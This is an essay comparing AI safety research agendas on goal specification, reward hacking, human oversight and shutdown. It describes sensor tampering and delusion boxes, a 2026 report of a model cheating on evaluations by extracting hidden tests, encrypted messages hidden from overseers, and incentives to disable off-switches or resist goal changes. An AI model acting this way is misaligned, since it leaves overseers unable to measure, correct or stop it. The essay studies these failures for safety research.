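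MIRI's chart matches safe exploration with none of the eight topics, probably because of a division of labour. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their problems, whereas Taylor and colleagues preferred topics that few people had explored. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* uses it as the example of a Concrete Problems question, one that comes up constantly in current systems, is fairly easy to study and will probably matter for more capable systems too.

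The kind of guarantee MIRI wanted may also have contributed. Taylor and colleagues gave the example "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." That guarantee doesn't cover the initial period, when a learner does most of its exploring. A KWIK learner makes no mistakes even at the start, but only because a human can supply the answer. If no pilot has flown a particular helicopter manoeuvre, people may not know what will happen, and then the only way to get a label is to try it.

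| List | Ambiguity identification | Conservative concepts | Conservative planning | Robustness to distributional shift | Safe exploration | Whitelisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Task-AGI list | Same, as "identifying ambiguous inductions" | Same, as "conservatism" | Part of "conservatism" | Absent as an item; ambiguity identification covers much of the detection half | Absent | Absent as an item; conservative concepts are a part of it |
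| Concrete Problems five | Mostly part of "robustness to distributional shift"; ambiguity without a shift is absent | Absent | Absent; cautious actions are a suggested response to a shift | Same | Same | Absent |
| MIRI eight | Same | Same | Absent | Absent as an item; ambiguity identification covers much of the detection half | Absent | Absent as an item; conservative concepts are a part of it |
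| Services list | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent; separating development from deployment does part of the work | Absent |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Absent | Part of "whitelisting" | Same, as "conservatism" | Absent | Absent | Same |

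## Goals about the world and the problem of reward hacking

Conservative concepts and well-chosen questions help only if the system is learning about the things its operators show it. It might instead be learning about the camera that records them or the person who labels them. Taylor and colleagues illustrated the difference with a system that has to make sure somebody gets lunch. Its builders place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. Alternatively, a person in the room presses a button whenever there is food, and each press delivers reward.

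Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person. Two goals fit the training data equally well. One is an *environmental goal*, that there is a sandwich in the room. The other is a *sensory goal*, that the camera, scale and button give the readings that go with a sandwich. Both goals led to the same behaviour when the system could only fetch sandwiches. Better sensors make faking harder, but Taylor and colleagues did not expect this to keep working against highly capable systems. They wanted a system that would give a low score to fooling all the sensors at once, even if it knew how.

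Arbital's *Environmental goals* has a similar example, in which an observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. The AI could make cheap fake apricots, take over the button, change what it perceives when someone presses the button, or take over the reward signal directly. A weak system can do none of these things, so its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

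### Pointing at a strawberry

The task-AGI list covers this problem under the heading "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". Yudkowsky's article of that name imagines two people teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. The first places objects in front of the AI's webcam. The second sits in a control room and presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The operators intend the labels to refer to the fruit, but the immediate cause of each label is her finger pressing the button, after she has seen the object and judged it to be a strawberry.

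Concepts further along that chain fit the labels better. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases. In one she mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, and in another she slips and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. "Real strawberries" then accounts for 998 labels, "things she takes for strawberries" for 999, and "whatever leads to a button press" for all 1,000. More data of the same kind would not help. Greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a system that understands fruit but not people can learn only the concept its operators wanted, while one that also understands people can learn the concepts that fit better.

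Asking questions can also fail. If the AI tests the button hypothesis by pressing the button itself, it gets a positive label that confirms the wrong concept. Yudkowsky suggested that it should ask in words or describe hypothetical cases in detail. A conservative AI would instead buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket as in training. Designers might also forbid the learned link between object and label from passing through the person in the control room. However, a very complicated description of the object could contain a hidden model of what fools that person, so this rule might not exclude the forbidden concept. One possible safeguard is to stop the strawberry concept from becoming more complex once the AI has learned it well enough.

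This is part of task identification, a broader entry on the same list. Yudkowsky's *Task identification problem* defines it as communicating the next task to the AGI and identifying which outcomes fulfil it. He noted that some designs might accept only labelled examples, not language. The operator of a language model can write "a real strawberry, not a plastic one", which makes communication much easier but doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue what the sentence describes.

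The strawberry problem and MIRI's "generalizable environmental goals" require the same behaviour. Taken literally, MIRI's question asks only for goals about the state of the environment, which includes whether a button is pressed. But Taylor and colleagues count tricking the person into pressing the button as a failure.

### A utility function for sandwiches

Taylor and colleagues also sketched a way to build an environmental goal. They assumed the system has already learned a model of the world, in which each state $S$ contains very many variables.

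1. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches. The state that the system believes the world is in becomes the goal state $G$.
2. A function $\phi$ summarises any state as a short list of numbers.
3. The utility of a state is the negative squared distance between its summary and that of the goal state:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S)-\phi(G)\rVert^2$$

The best possible score is 0, for a state whose summary matches that of $G$, so the choice of $\phi$ determines which states score well. If $\phi$ recorded only the current camera image, a photograph of a sandwich would score perfectly. The proposal is to choose $\phi$ so that a simple function of the summary predicts what the system would observe later, given the actions it might take.

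In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room. In state B, the system has put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The current readings are identical. But if the system moved the camera, it would show that the photograph is flat, so a summary that predicts future observations has to distinguish B from A.

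State C is harder to distinguish from state A. The system unplugs its camera and scale and connects itself to a virtual world that it has programmed, which Ring and Orseau called a *delusion box* in 2011. Its observations can then match those of state A whatever it does next, so $\phi$ can predict them without separating the two states. This is a form of *wireheading*, in which a system takes over the signal that measures its success. Taylor and colleagues saw no clear reason for a system to do this when asked for a sandwich, but thought it more likely if the real task were very difficult.

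The suggested repair uses the moment just before C, when the system could still back out and see that there is no sandwich. The summary of that moment should therefore be far from A's. If $\phi$ may change only slowly, C's summary must stay close to the earlier one, and so must also be far from A's. In the following invented example, $\phi$ is a single number, A matches the goal state exactly, and the restriction lets $\phi$ change by at most 1 per step.

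| State | $\phi$, unrestricted | $U$ | $\phi$, slow | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: photograph, rock and tricked person | 5 | −25 | 5 | −25 |
| Just before C | 6 | −36 | 6 | −36 |
| C: first moment in the delusion box | 0 | 0 | At least 5 | −25 or lower |

The restriction works at first, but after six steps in the box, $\phi$ could have drifted back to 0. A tighter limit would delay the drift, but it would also delay recognition of a real sandwich that somebody suddenly carried in. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach worth exploring but said it still needed formal and experimental work.

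Arbital describes a less ambitious alternative: training an agent not to tamper. The trainers widen the agent's range of actions in stages, and each stage adds an easier way to get reward without an apricot. At first, an extra signal marks each trick as fake. The trainers then switch that signal off and see whether the agent still avoids new tricks. To pass, the agent must also use its new abilities to get better at providing apricots, so freezing its learning would not work. Yudkowsky thought this approach was much easier to try with the tools of the time, but shallower. If an intruder began to interfere with the button, an agent whose goal is a real apricot should carry on as before, whereas an agent that has only learned not to tamper might start following the intruder's signals.

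In later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for the right concept inside a model. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, ARC tries to pick out gliders, a kind of moving pattern in that simulated world, by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. ARC expects the same ideas to apply to identifying a strawberry within a model of physics.

### How much of reward hacking is about sensors?

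Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" to describe cases where an objective function has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats the designer's intent, and they described six sources of the problem. Taylor and colleagues claimed that all reward hacking can be seen as a failure to specify suitable environmental goals, which can be tested against each of the six sources.

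| Source | Example | Would a goal about the world help? |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | Yes |
| Environmental embedding | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts the score | Yes |
| Complicated systems | A bug in the reward code allows an enormous reward | Partly; the code for the new goal could have bugs too |
| Abstract rewards | A learned reward function gives extreme scores to strange inputs | Only if the system has also learned the right concept |
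| Goodhart's law | A robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain | No |
| Feedback loops | An algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular | No |

The bleach case is the clearest counterexample. In an ordinary office, a robot that uses more bleach has usually done more cleaning, so a designer might reward it for the amount it uses. Even if a perfect meter that the robot cannot tamper with measures the bleach, so that the goal is entirely about the world, the robot still pours bleach away to increase its reward. Similarly, a robot that earns a point for each mess it cleans can earn more points by making real messes and actually cleaning them up.

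A goal that a robot can game is presumably not "suitable", but reading the word that way makes the claim true by definition and gives a designer no guidance. In its announcement of the paper, MIRI more modestly called environmental goals one strategy for avoiding reward hacking. That seems right, since they are a means to that end rather than a part of it. A designer could also prevent tampering by keeping the sensors out of the system's reach.

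Amodei and colleagues proposed ten remedies for reward hacking. Five change the goal or make it more accurate, four protect or monitor the mechanisms around it, and one can do either.

| Remedy | What the designers do | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | Turn the reward function into an agent that hunts for cases the system rates highly and a human rates low; it has to be the more powerful of the two | Goal |
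| Model lookahead | Base reward on the future states the system plans for, so that a plan to replace the reward function scores badly in advance | Goal |
| Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward | Goal |
| Counterexample resistance | Make learned reward functions harder to fool, for example by training them on inputs that fooled them | Goal |
| Variable indifference | Have the system optimise some variables without trying to influence others, such as human behaviour | Goal |
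| Multiple rewards | Combine several proxies for the goal, or several physical copies of one reward function; a single trick may still defeat them all | Both |
| Adversarial blinding | Keep the system from learning how its reward is generated | Engineering |
| Careful engineering | Test or formally verify parts of the system, and isolate it from its reward signal | Engineering |
| Reward pretraining | Fix the reward function before the system starts to act, at the price of learning nothing more about the goal | Engineering |
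| Trip wires | Plant weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and stop the system if it exploits one | Engineering |

Careful engineering can protect the score counter from tampering, but it doesn't stop a robot rewarded for using bleach from pouring it down the drain, because the robot leaves the counter alone. Model lookahead, which rewards an agent for the future states it plans to reach, doesn't help if the reward is for seeing no mess, since a plan to close its eyes would score well. For experiments, Amodei and colleagues suggested physics simulations in which an agent could bend the light around itself, so that delusion boxes, where an agent distorts its own perception to gain reward, would arise naturally.

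### Cheating by language models in 2026

By 2026, reward hacking had become common enough to interfere with the measurement of AI abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software.

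| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The last estimate is more than twenty times the first. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success may overrate one that couldn't. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

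These cases resemble the sandwich example, where passing the tests corresponds to the camera image and solving the task corresponds to lunch. But some of the strategies broke the rules of the task, so poor communication of the goal can't easily explain all of them. Communication may still matter, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat.

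OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its system card, as quoted by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. This fault is related to reward hacking but not necessarily an example of it, because an agent can exceed its instructions without gaining any score. Other models have cheated too. According to a machine-made summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

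The system card also contains a mild example of Goodhart's law. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, can favour long answers because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and leaves the details of this penalty out of the models' prompts. The correction lowers GPT-5.1's score from 48.0 to 39.6 and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives shorter answers, from 64.1 to 60.5. The test involves no sensor, and a model could raise its uncorrected score without breaking any rule.

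METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better and had monitored its internal use, so METR thought worse tendencies would probably have been noticed too. METR would worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to evade detection. Amodei and colleagues had raised the same concern about trip wires, which a capable agent might recognise and avoid while cheating elsewhere. METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

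### Lists that take the goal for granted

The 2015 corrigibility desiderata take the agent's normal goal, $U_N$, as given. Their ban on deceiving programmers would rule out using a plastic strawberry to fool them, but it would not rule out a robot closing its eyes to game its reward.

The 2022 principles require a task with limits but do not cover how to convey it. The full text in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* advises against giving the machine its operators' complete values, partly because a hostile superintelligence could then threaten it with the outcomes it values least. The builders still have to specify the strawberry task. The principle of behaviorism, under which the machine does not model other minds in detail, incidentally makes it harder to learn the wrong concept "whatever fools the person in the control room", but it does not rule out using a small robot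 to press that person's button.

A list of limits may leave out goal specification because limits are mainly protection against a badly specified goal. MIRI's chart separates the two, putting environmental goals and reward hacking under "high reliability" and impact measures and mild optimization under "error tolerance". The limits also apply to any task, whereas somebody has to specify each goal separately. If the limits hold, a system with the wrong goal might make one plastic strawberry and stop, which is useless but harmless, though a drug that passes every test without curing anyone would be much worse. MIRI's earlier agenda, as excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, warned that error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are aligned with human interests, so the lists seem to leave goal specification to other work.

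Drexler's services have bounded tasks, but his list also has no item on how a system acquires the right task. His predictive models of human approval come closest. A planner that maximised predicted approval would have the strawberry problem again, because it would be optimising for the person's judgement rather than the fruit. The models are safer for checking plans the system has made for some other purpose.

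| List | Task identification | Environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent | Absent; the ban on deception does part of the work |
| Task-AGI list | Same | Same, as "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" | Absent as an item; "look where I'm pointing" is a means to it |
| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent as an item; they are a means to "avoiding reward hacking" | Same |
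| MIRI eight | Absent as an item; "generalizable environmental goals" is a part of it | Same | Absent as an item; "generalizable environmental goals" is a means to it |
| Services list | Absent | Absent | Absent; predictive models of human approval come closest |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Absent; taskishness assumes it | Absent | Absent; mild optimization does part of the work |

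## Human oversight, transparency and imitation

Even a system that pursues its intended goal needs somebody to check its work. The six lists have fourteen entries on obstacles to this checking, and entries with similar names often address different obstacles. A thorough check may take more time than anyone has. People may be unable to judge the work however long they examine it, or the reasoning behind it may consist of numbers that nobody can interpret. Having a person approve every step instead may make the system too slow to be worth using.

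| Obstacle | Entries that address it |
|---|---|
| Human judgement is expensive | "Scalable oversight" (Concrete Problems five); "predictive models of human approval" (services list) |
| The system's work is hard to judge | "Informed oversight" (MIRI eight); "online checkability" (task-AGI list); "separate superior questioners" (2022 principles) |
| Its reasoning is unreadable | "Plan transparency", "transparency" and "effable optimization" (task-AGI list); "functional transparency" (services list); "conceptual legibility" (2022 principles) |
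| A human must approve each step | "Human oversight" (services list); "operator-looping" (2022 principles); "robust human imitation" (MIRI eight); "safe imitation for act-based agents" (task-AGI list) |

Imitation belongs in the last row because a system that can predict what its operator would do doesn't have to wait for the operator. The placement of the task-AGI entries is partly guesswork, since Yudkowsky named most of them without explaining them. "Effable optimization" is the opposite of *cognitive uncontainability*, in which a system may use strategies its operators could not have thought of. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky comes closest to explaining the purpose of the other entries, which is that a user should be able to confirm that a plan is acceptable by asking a series of further questions.

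### When inspection costs too much

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot that should maximise how happy its user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. If the robot trains on 10,000 office cleanings and each inspection takes three hours, inspecting them all would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. The user could instead inspect 100 cleanings in detail, which would take 300 hours, and answer "Is the room clean?" after another 1,000, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. A camera could check for visible dirt after the rest.

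*Scalable oversight* is the problem of getting an agent to behave well using a few judgements that take a lot of effort and many that take little. The main proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which an agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well in all of them. A simple agent would learn only from the episodes where it sees the reward, which would be very slow. A better agent would also use those episodes to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and under what conditions. It might also choose which episodes the user should inspect.

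Amodei and colleagues thought this could encourage openness. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the real reward, so the robot spoils a signal it needs for learning. But the incentive works only if the detailed inspection includes lifting the rug. Easily obtained signals like the user's reaction also have to stay reliable as the robot gets better at producing them, and in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton such signals did not.

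The paper makes two other suggestions. In *distant supervision*, people supply rough facts about the output as a whole, for example that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, delegates the details to sub-agents and rewards them. The top-level agent needs few human judgements because it makes few decisions. However, the sub-agents may pursue their rewards at the expense of the top-level agent's goals, and its human operators already face the same problem with the top-level agent.

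### When inspection would not settle the matter

All of these proposals assume that a detailed inspection gives the right answer. Taylor and colleagues described a case in which it may not. A system trained to write original novels could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. A reader comparing the two books would easily see the copying, but might have to search a whole library to find the one the system copied.

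A reader far more intelligent than the system may still miss plagiarism, because it is easier to commit than to detect. The same paper gives a second example, in which a program that draws cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of its pictures. Those bits ought to be random, and encrypted text looks random too, so even a much more intelligent overseer cannot tell these pictures from ones without messages unless it has the key.

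*Informed oversight* is the problem of training a system to act in ways that an overseer can assess accurately. Taylor and colleagues called it slightly different from scalable oversight, because it concerns complex and potentially deceptive systems, and feedback on them need not be expensive. The difference seems larger than that. With unlimited time, the robot's user could inspect every visit, which would solve scalable oversight. The cat pictures would still be as hard to judge as before. Even a perfectly honest robot with simple work needs scalable oversight if its user is busy. The plagiarised novel falls in between, since a reader with unlimited time could compare it with every book in the library.

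MIRI's agenda also covers part of scalable oversight under ambiguity identification, which means recognising situations where the training data don't determine the right reward. The cleaning robot, for example, would recognise that it should ask about a stray phone but not about a sweet wrapper. Ambiguity identification doesn't include learning from the 9,900 visits that nobody inspected in detail. None of the MIRI eight covers that part of scalable oversight, which is about making scarce answers go further.

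### An action and a report

Paul Christiano suggested training a system to output a report $r$ along with each action $a$, to help the overseer evaluate the action. If the system is writing a novel, $a$ is the novel and $r$ lists the works it refers to or copies. The system earns credit for a well-rated novel and also for an informative report, even if the report lowers the novel's rating.

Some invented scores show how this should work and where it can fail. Suppose an original story earns 6 points. A reworded classic earns 9 if the overseer doesn't know its source and 0 if the report names the source. An informative report adds $w$ points.

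| Output | Overseer can recognise an incomplete report | Overseer can't |
|---|---|---|
| Original story, honest report | $6 + w$ | $6 + w$ |
| Copied story, honest report | $w$ | $w$ |
| Copied story, source left out | $9$ | $9 + w$ |

In the middle column, any $w$ above 3 makes the original story the best choice. In the right-hand column, no value of $w$ is enough, because an honest report on an original story and a dishonest report on a copied one both list no source. The proposal therefore still needs some independent way to check reports. Taylor and colleagues also found it difficult to specify the form of the report. A list of sources can expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and they did not know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence the designers had never considered.

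The 2022 principle of *separate superior questioners* adds a second system. In the full text, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, one part of the machine searches for a solution and a separate part answers a yes-or-no safety question about that solution, such as whether a plan for one day has effects over the next year. The questioner may be somewhat more capable than the solution-finder and look further ahead, because it doesn't build anything. Its answers may set off warnings, but the solution-finder must not use those answers.

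This last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the questioner misses 1% of harmful plans. If the solution-finder keeps submitting harmful plans until one passes, and the misses are independent, the chance that one gets through within 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Operators who respond to every warning by running the machine again would produce the same effect more slowly.

### Readable concepts or known functions

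Overseers can check a system's work more easily if they can see how the system produced it. If the novel-writing system's plan includes a step for rewording an old book, they can spot the plagiarism without searching through existing books for a match.

Under the 2022 principle of *conceptual legibility*, intermediate solutions at every level should have reasonably short descriptions in the operators' own concepts, so that the operators can inspect the machine's internal state and understand it. Otherwise, the machine may have a plan that no human can follow and may have to compose an explanation of it. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* treats composing such an explanation as obviously dangerous, because the machine would be trying to bring about a state in its operators' brains that it defines as "understanding", and a false explanation might achieve that more easily than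 a true one.

Drexler expects much less from the inside of a system. He regards opacity as the norm in deep learning and thinks it unwise to assume that future systems will be readable. He argues that operators can still have *functional transparency*, which means knowing what an opaque component can do without knowing how it does it. There are several ways to get this knowledge:

- Operators can control what goes into a component. It cannot pass on information that it never received, however it encodes its messages.
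- They can train another network to extract a particular kind of information from the component's internal representation. If this fails, the information is probably not there.
- They can record which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request to one that synthesises neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

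The last of these, which Drexler calls a kind of "mind reading", has limits. The record shows that the food system requested information about neurotoxins, but not whether the purpose was to poison somebody or to check a shipment for contamination. Readable reasoning might reveal the purpose. The method also depends on separate services, because a single general model that can plan meals and do chemistry doesn't need to send a request that anyone could record. By Drexler's own account, the extraction method works on representations that are not "adversarially opaque", so it is little use against a system that is hiding something.

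His claim that opaque algorithms can have understandable functions is right, then, for a system built from components with known jobs. But functional transparency doesn't replace the 2022 demand for conceptual legibility, because the two give operators different knowledge. *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes three research programmes: "open agency" builds more transparent agents out of parts that remain black boxes, interpretability makes the parts less opaque, and a third programme would move to a different kind of AI. Open agency offers functional transparency, while conceptual legibility needs one of the other two programmes.

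Taylor and colleagues considered transparency a good first step towards informed oversight. One method they cited explains a single decision by an opaque classifier. It fits a simple formula to the classifier's behaviour near that case, so an operator can see which inputs mattered most. They doubted that methods like this, which treat the system as a black box, would work for highly capable systems. They also noted that transparency research had not yet dealt with systems that might manipulate their supervisors.

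### Written reasoning and oversight in 2025 and 2026

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act, which gives operators something like Christiano's report in ordinary language. But conceptual legibility requires inspecting the computation that produced the action, and reading this text is not the same, because the text is another output of the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, which reassured METR and gives some support for reading models' reasoning. But its reasoning was useful evidence partly because of how OpenAI had trained it, and another developer might train differently. Rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning is like rewarding the cleaning robot for the absence of visible dirt. If such a model's reasoning showed no sign of misbehavior, that would be hard to interpret.

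The evidence on scalable oversight is also mixed. Step-by-step approval worked in the MONA experiments, but those used small environments where the overseer could tell good steps from bad ones. Longer work is harder to score correctly. METR found cheating among successful runs, which makes a pass mark alone a poor guide but also suggests that closer inspection can still catch a good deal of cheating. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the viability of scalable oversight a key open question. These results leave it open because none involves an overseer facing a system well beyond human ability.

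### Putting a person in the loop

Operators can avoid some of these difficulties by doing part of the work themselves. Under the 2022 principle of *operator-looping*, they take over key or dangerous pieces of thinking wherever this doesn't slow the machine so much that it becomes useless. Suppose a design job has 1,000 steps that take the machine one second each, about 17 minutes in all. Having a person approve every step, at a minute each, would add about 17 hours, while having them perform only the five dangerous steps, at ten minutes each, would add about 50 minutes. The person must understand those steps to perform them, so operator-looping depends on legibility.

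Drexler uses "human oversight" more broadly and divides human involvement in AI research into three roles. *Participation* is acting within the research process, which may delay it. *Guidance* is setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* is watching such things as information flows and resources so that people can intervene. He argues that basic AI research could become very fast without giving up guidance or monitoring, because both can take place outside the process. Operator-looping is a form of participation. The 2022 principles call for it wherever practical, while Drexler would make participation optional in basic research.

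He does not extend this argument to applications, many of which he expects to need extensive human involvement. In biomedical research, for example, laws and institutional rules typically already require oversight. He also does not specify what the monitors would have to look for, which is the starting question for informed oversight.

A person who approves proposals depends on the system's account of them. As a partial remedy, Drexler suggests optimising advice for its results *given that the client accepts it*. Let $v$ be the value of a proposal if the client carries it out, $p$ the probability that the client accepts it, and 0 the value of a rejected proposal. A system that optimises for results maximises $p \times v$. It recommends a glossy design with $v = 8$ and $p = 0.9$ (score 7.2) over a better one with $v = 10$ and $p = 0.5$ (score 5). It can also raise its score by exaggerating.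 A system that optimises for results given acceptance compares only the values, 8 and 10, so it recommends the better design, and persuasion does not raise its score. Drexler adds that competition may still favour appealing advice over good advice, because clients choose which systems to use.

Drexler's predictive models of human approval would reduce the number of decisions a person has to review. Developers could train them on news, history, fiction, law and court records, and on difficult cases that people invent to fool the model. He expects such a model to predict what people care about more reliably than whether they would approve. A plan should therefore go to a human when it involves something people care about and the model's prediction of their approval is uncertain. The models may miss harms that nobody could have predicted, but they should do better against a perverse plan, because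 its intended consequences are already visible. Drexler thinks that approval may be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

### Imitation as the extreme case

A system that identifies ambiguities stops and consults a person when it is unsure. Taylor and colleagues extended this idea by making the system's whole goal to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. Nobody has to write down human values or be available to approve each step. If the system optimises this goal correctly, the outcome should be no worse than if that human had the system's abilities.

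One question about imitating humans is whether anyone can define a score that rises only as the imitation improves. Without one, a system might perform brain surgery on the trusted human to find out what the human would have done. One candidate uses two networks, where the first answers questions and the second is trained to distinguish its answers from a person's. If the second network can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the first will learn to write grammatical nonsense. The second network is acting as an overseer, so this is the same problem that human overseers face. Another candidate, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It assumes that people act roughly as their goals require, although they are often irrational or ill-informed.

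Imitation may also be impractical for difficult tasks. To imitate an engineer inventing a new kind of jet engine, a system may need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which Taylor and colleagues thought might be much harder to learn than engineering. A commenter in the discussion *Just imitate humans* argued similarly that imitations accurate enough to be safe are a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, so they will probably take more computing power or research. If so, developers could build unsafe human-level AI first.

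Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute a different objection, that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. They examine six arguments for it, including that the learner might only pretend to have the intended aims, and explain why they think each fails. Their conclusion does not show that imitation could produce a jet engine, or at what cost.

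*Approval-directed agents* relax the requirement by taking the actions that a human would rate highly, even if the human would not have thought of them. An engineer can test an engine that she could never have designed, so such an agent may surpass her at design. But the agent then has an incentive to produce whatever passes her tests, so it depends on informed oversight in a way that pure imitation does not.

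In the discussion under Yudkowsky's list of open problems, one commenter wanted to replace most of the list with this approach. An agent told to paint all the cars pink would take the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. Users would reject plans with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid them without a separate impact measure. The reply was that a learned concept might look perfect in tests that resemble the training, and that people might not discover its flaws until the stakes were highest.

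The same commenter gave a small example of what can go wrong, from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. Instead, the robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. Adding information about the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem once somebody had noticed it.

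Imitation and approval models also conflict with the 2022 principles. The behaviorism principle rules out detailed models of other minds, and an imitator may need such a model, so imitation's absence from the list looks deliberate.

| List | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | Human imitation | Predictive models of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent; the ban on deception does part of the work | Absent | Absent |
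| Task-AGI list | Absent as an item; ambiguity identification covers when to ask | Possibly the same as "online checkability", which has no explanation | Same, as "safe imitation for act-based agents" | Absent |
| Concrete Problems five | Same | Absent | Absent | A means to "scalable oversight", as learned reward models |
| MIRI eight | Split: knowing when to ask is part of "inductive ambiguity identification"; the rest is absent | Same | Same | Absent as an item; a means to approval-directed agents |
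| Services list | Absent as an item; predictive models of approval are a means to it | Part of "human oversight" | Absent | Same |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Absent | Absent as an item; legibility and separate questioners are means to it | Absent; behaviorism conflicts with it | Absent; behaviorism conflicts with it |

| List | Conceptual legibility | Functional transparency | Operator-looping | Separate questioners |
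|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Task-AGI list | Probably the same, as "plan transparency" and "transparency" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent as an item; adversarial reward functions come closest |
| MIRI eight | Absent as an item; a means to "informed oversight" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
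| Services list | Absent | Same | Part of "human oversight", as optional participation | Absent as an item; AI critics and monitors are a means to "human oversight" |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Same | Absent | Same | Same |

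## Shutdown, correction and the pursuit of resources

Oversight only helps if operators can act on what they find, for instance by stopping a system or changing its goal. A system that plans ahead may have a reason to prevent both. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) illustrates this with a standard example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes a step in fetching the coffee.

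The machine can have a reason to disable its off switch without fearing death. Suppose it succeeds on 99% of trips when nobody interferes, and somebody switches it off on 2% of trips. Its chance of success is then $0.98 \times 0.99$, or about 97%. Disabling the switch raises that to 99%, so a machine that maximises its chance of success will disable the switch if it can do so easily. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

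Taylor and colleagues summarise Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that most goals give an agent reasons to keep that goal, avoid destruction, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and improve its own thinking. These reasons, which include a reason to avoid shutdown, are called *instrumental incentives* because acting on them helps with almost any goal. For example, a robot with the goal of painting cars would paint fewer of them if its operators changed its goal to mowing lawns. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, even if it knows that they meant to build a lawnmower, and to hide the mistake from them.

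A bounded task weakens an AI's incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't remove it. A robot whose job ends at five o'clock has no reason to keep running after that, but it still has a reason to avoid being switched off earlier. Mild optimization doesn't remove the incentive either, because a plan that is good enough for the task may still involve disabling the off switch.

### The 2015 desiderata

Soares and colleagues asked for four general behaviours: accepting correction and shutdown, not deceiving or manipulating the programmers, repairing or reporting broken safety measures, and preserving corrigibility in any successor. They treated acceptance as the minimum and preferred an agent that helps its programmers alter it or turn it off. They thought that failing to produce such agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

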